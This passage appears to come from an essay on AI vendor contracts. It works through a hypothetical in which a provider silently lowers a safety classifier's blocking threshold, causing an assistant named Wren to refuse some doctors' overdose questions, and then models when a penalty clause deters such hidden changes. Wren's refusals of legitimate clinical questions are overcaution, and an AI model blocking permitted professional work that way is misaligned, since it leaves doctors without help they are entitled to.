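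Suppose Fernhill lowers Marlow's blocking threshold from 0.97 to 0.90 on March 1, 2027, and doesn't log the change. Wren begins refusing some of the doctors' questions about overdoses. Marlow's tests detect the change on March 8 and confirm it on March 9, although the receipts still list the old entry. Fernhill restores the threshold on March 12. Its records show that the change began on March 1, so it owes Marlow for 12 days, or $120,000. If Fernhill had logged the change, Marlow could still have complained about the wrong threshold, but Fernhill would have owed nothing under this clause.

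Whether the clause deters Fernhill depends on the chance of being caught. If q is the probability that Marlow can prove an omission, L the payment per day and g what Fernhill gains per day by hiding the change, then hiding it is a bad bet when

q · L > g

With a 20% chance of proof and a payment of $10,000, the clause deters any omission worth less than $2,000 a day. Attested receipts might raise the chance of proof to 80%, which would raise that threshold to $8,000 a day. If 50 similar customers have the same clause and one unlogged change affects them all, Fernhill risks $500,000 a day. The eighth term is there so that evidence from any one of these customers can support the other 49 claims, and Fernhill's lawyers will probably try hardest to remove it.
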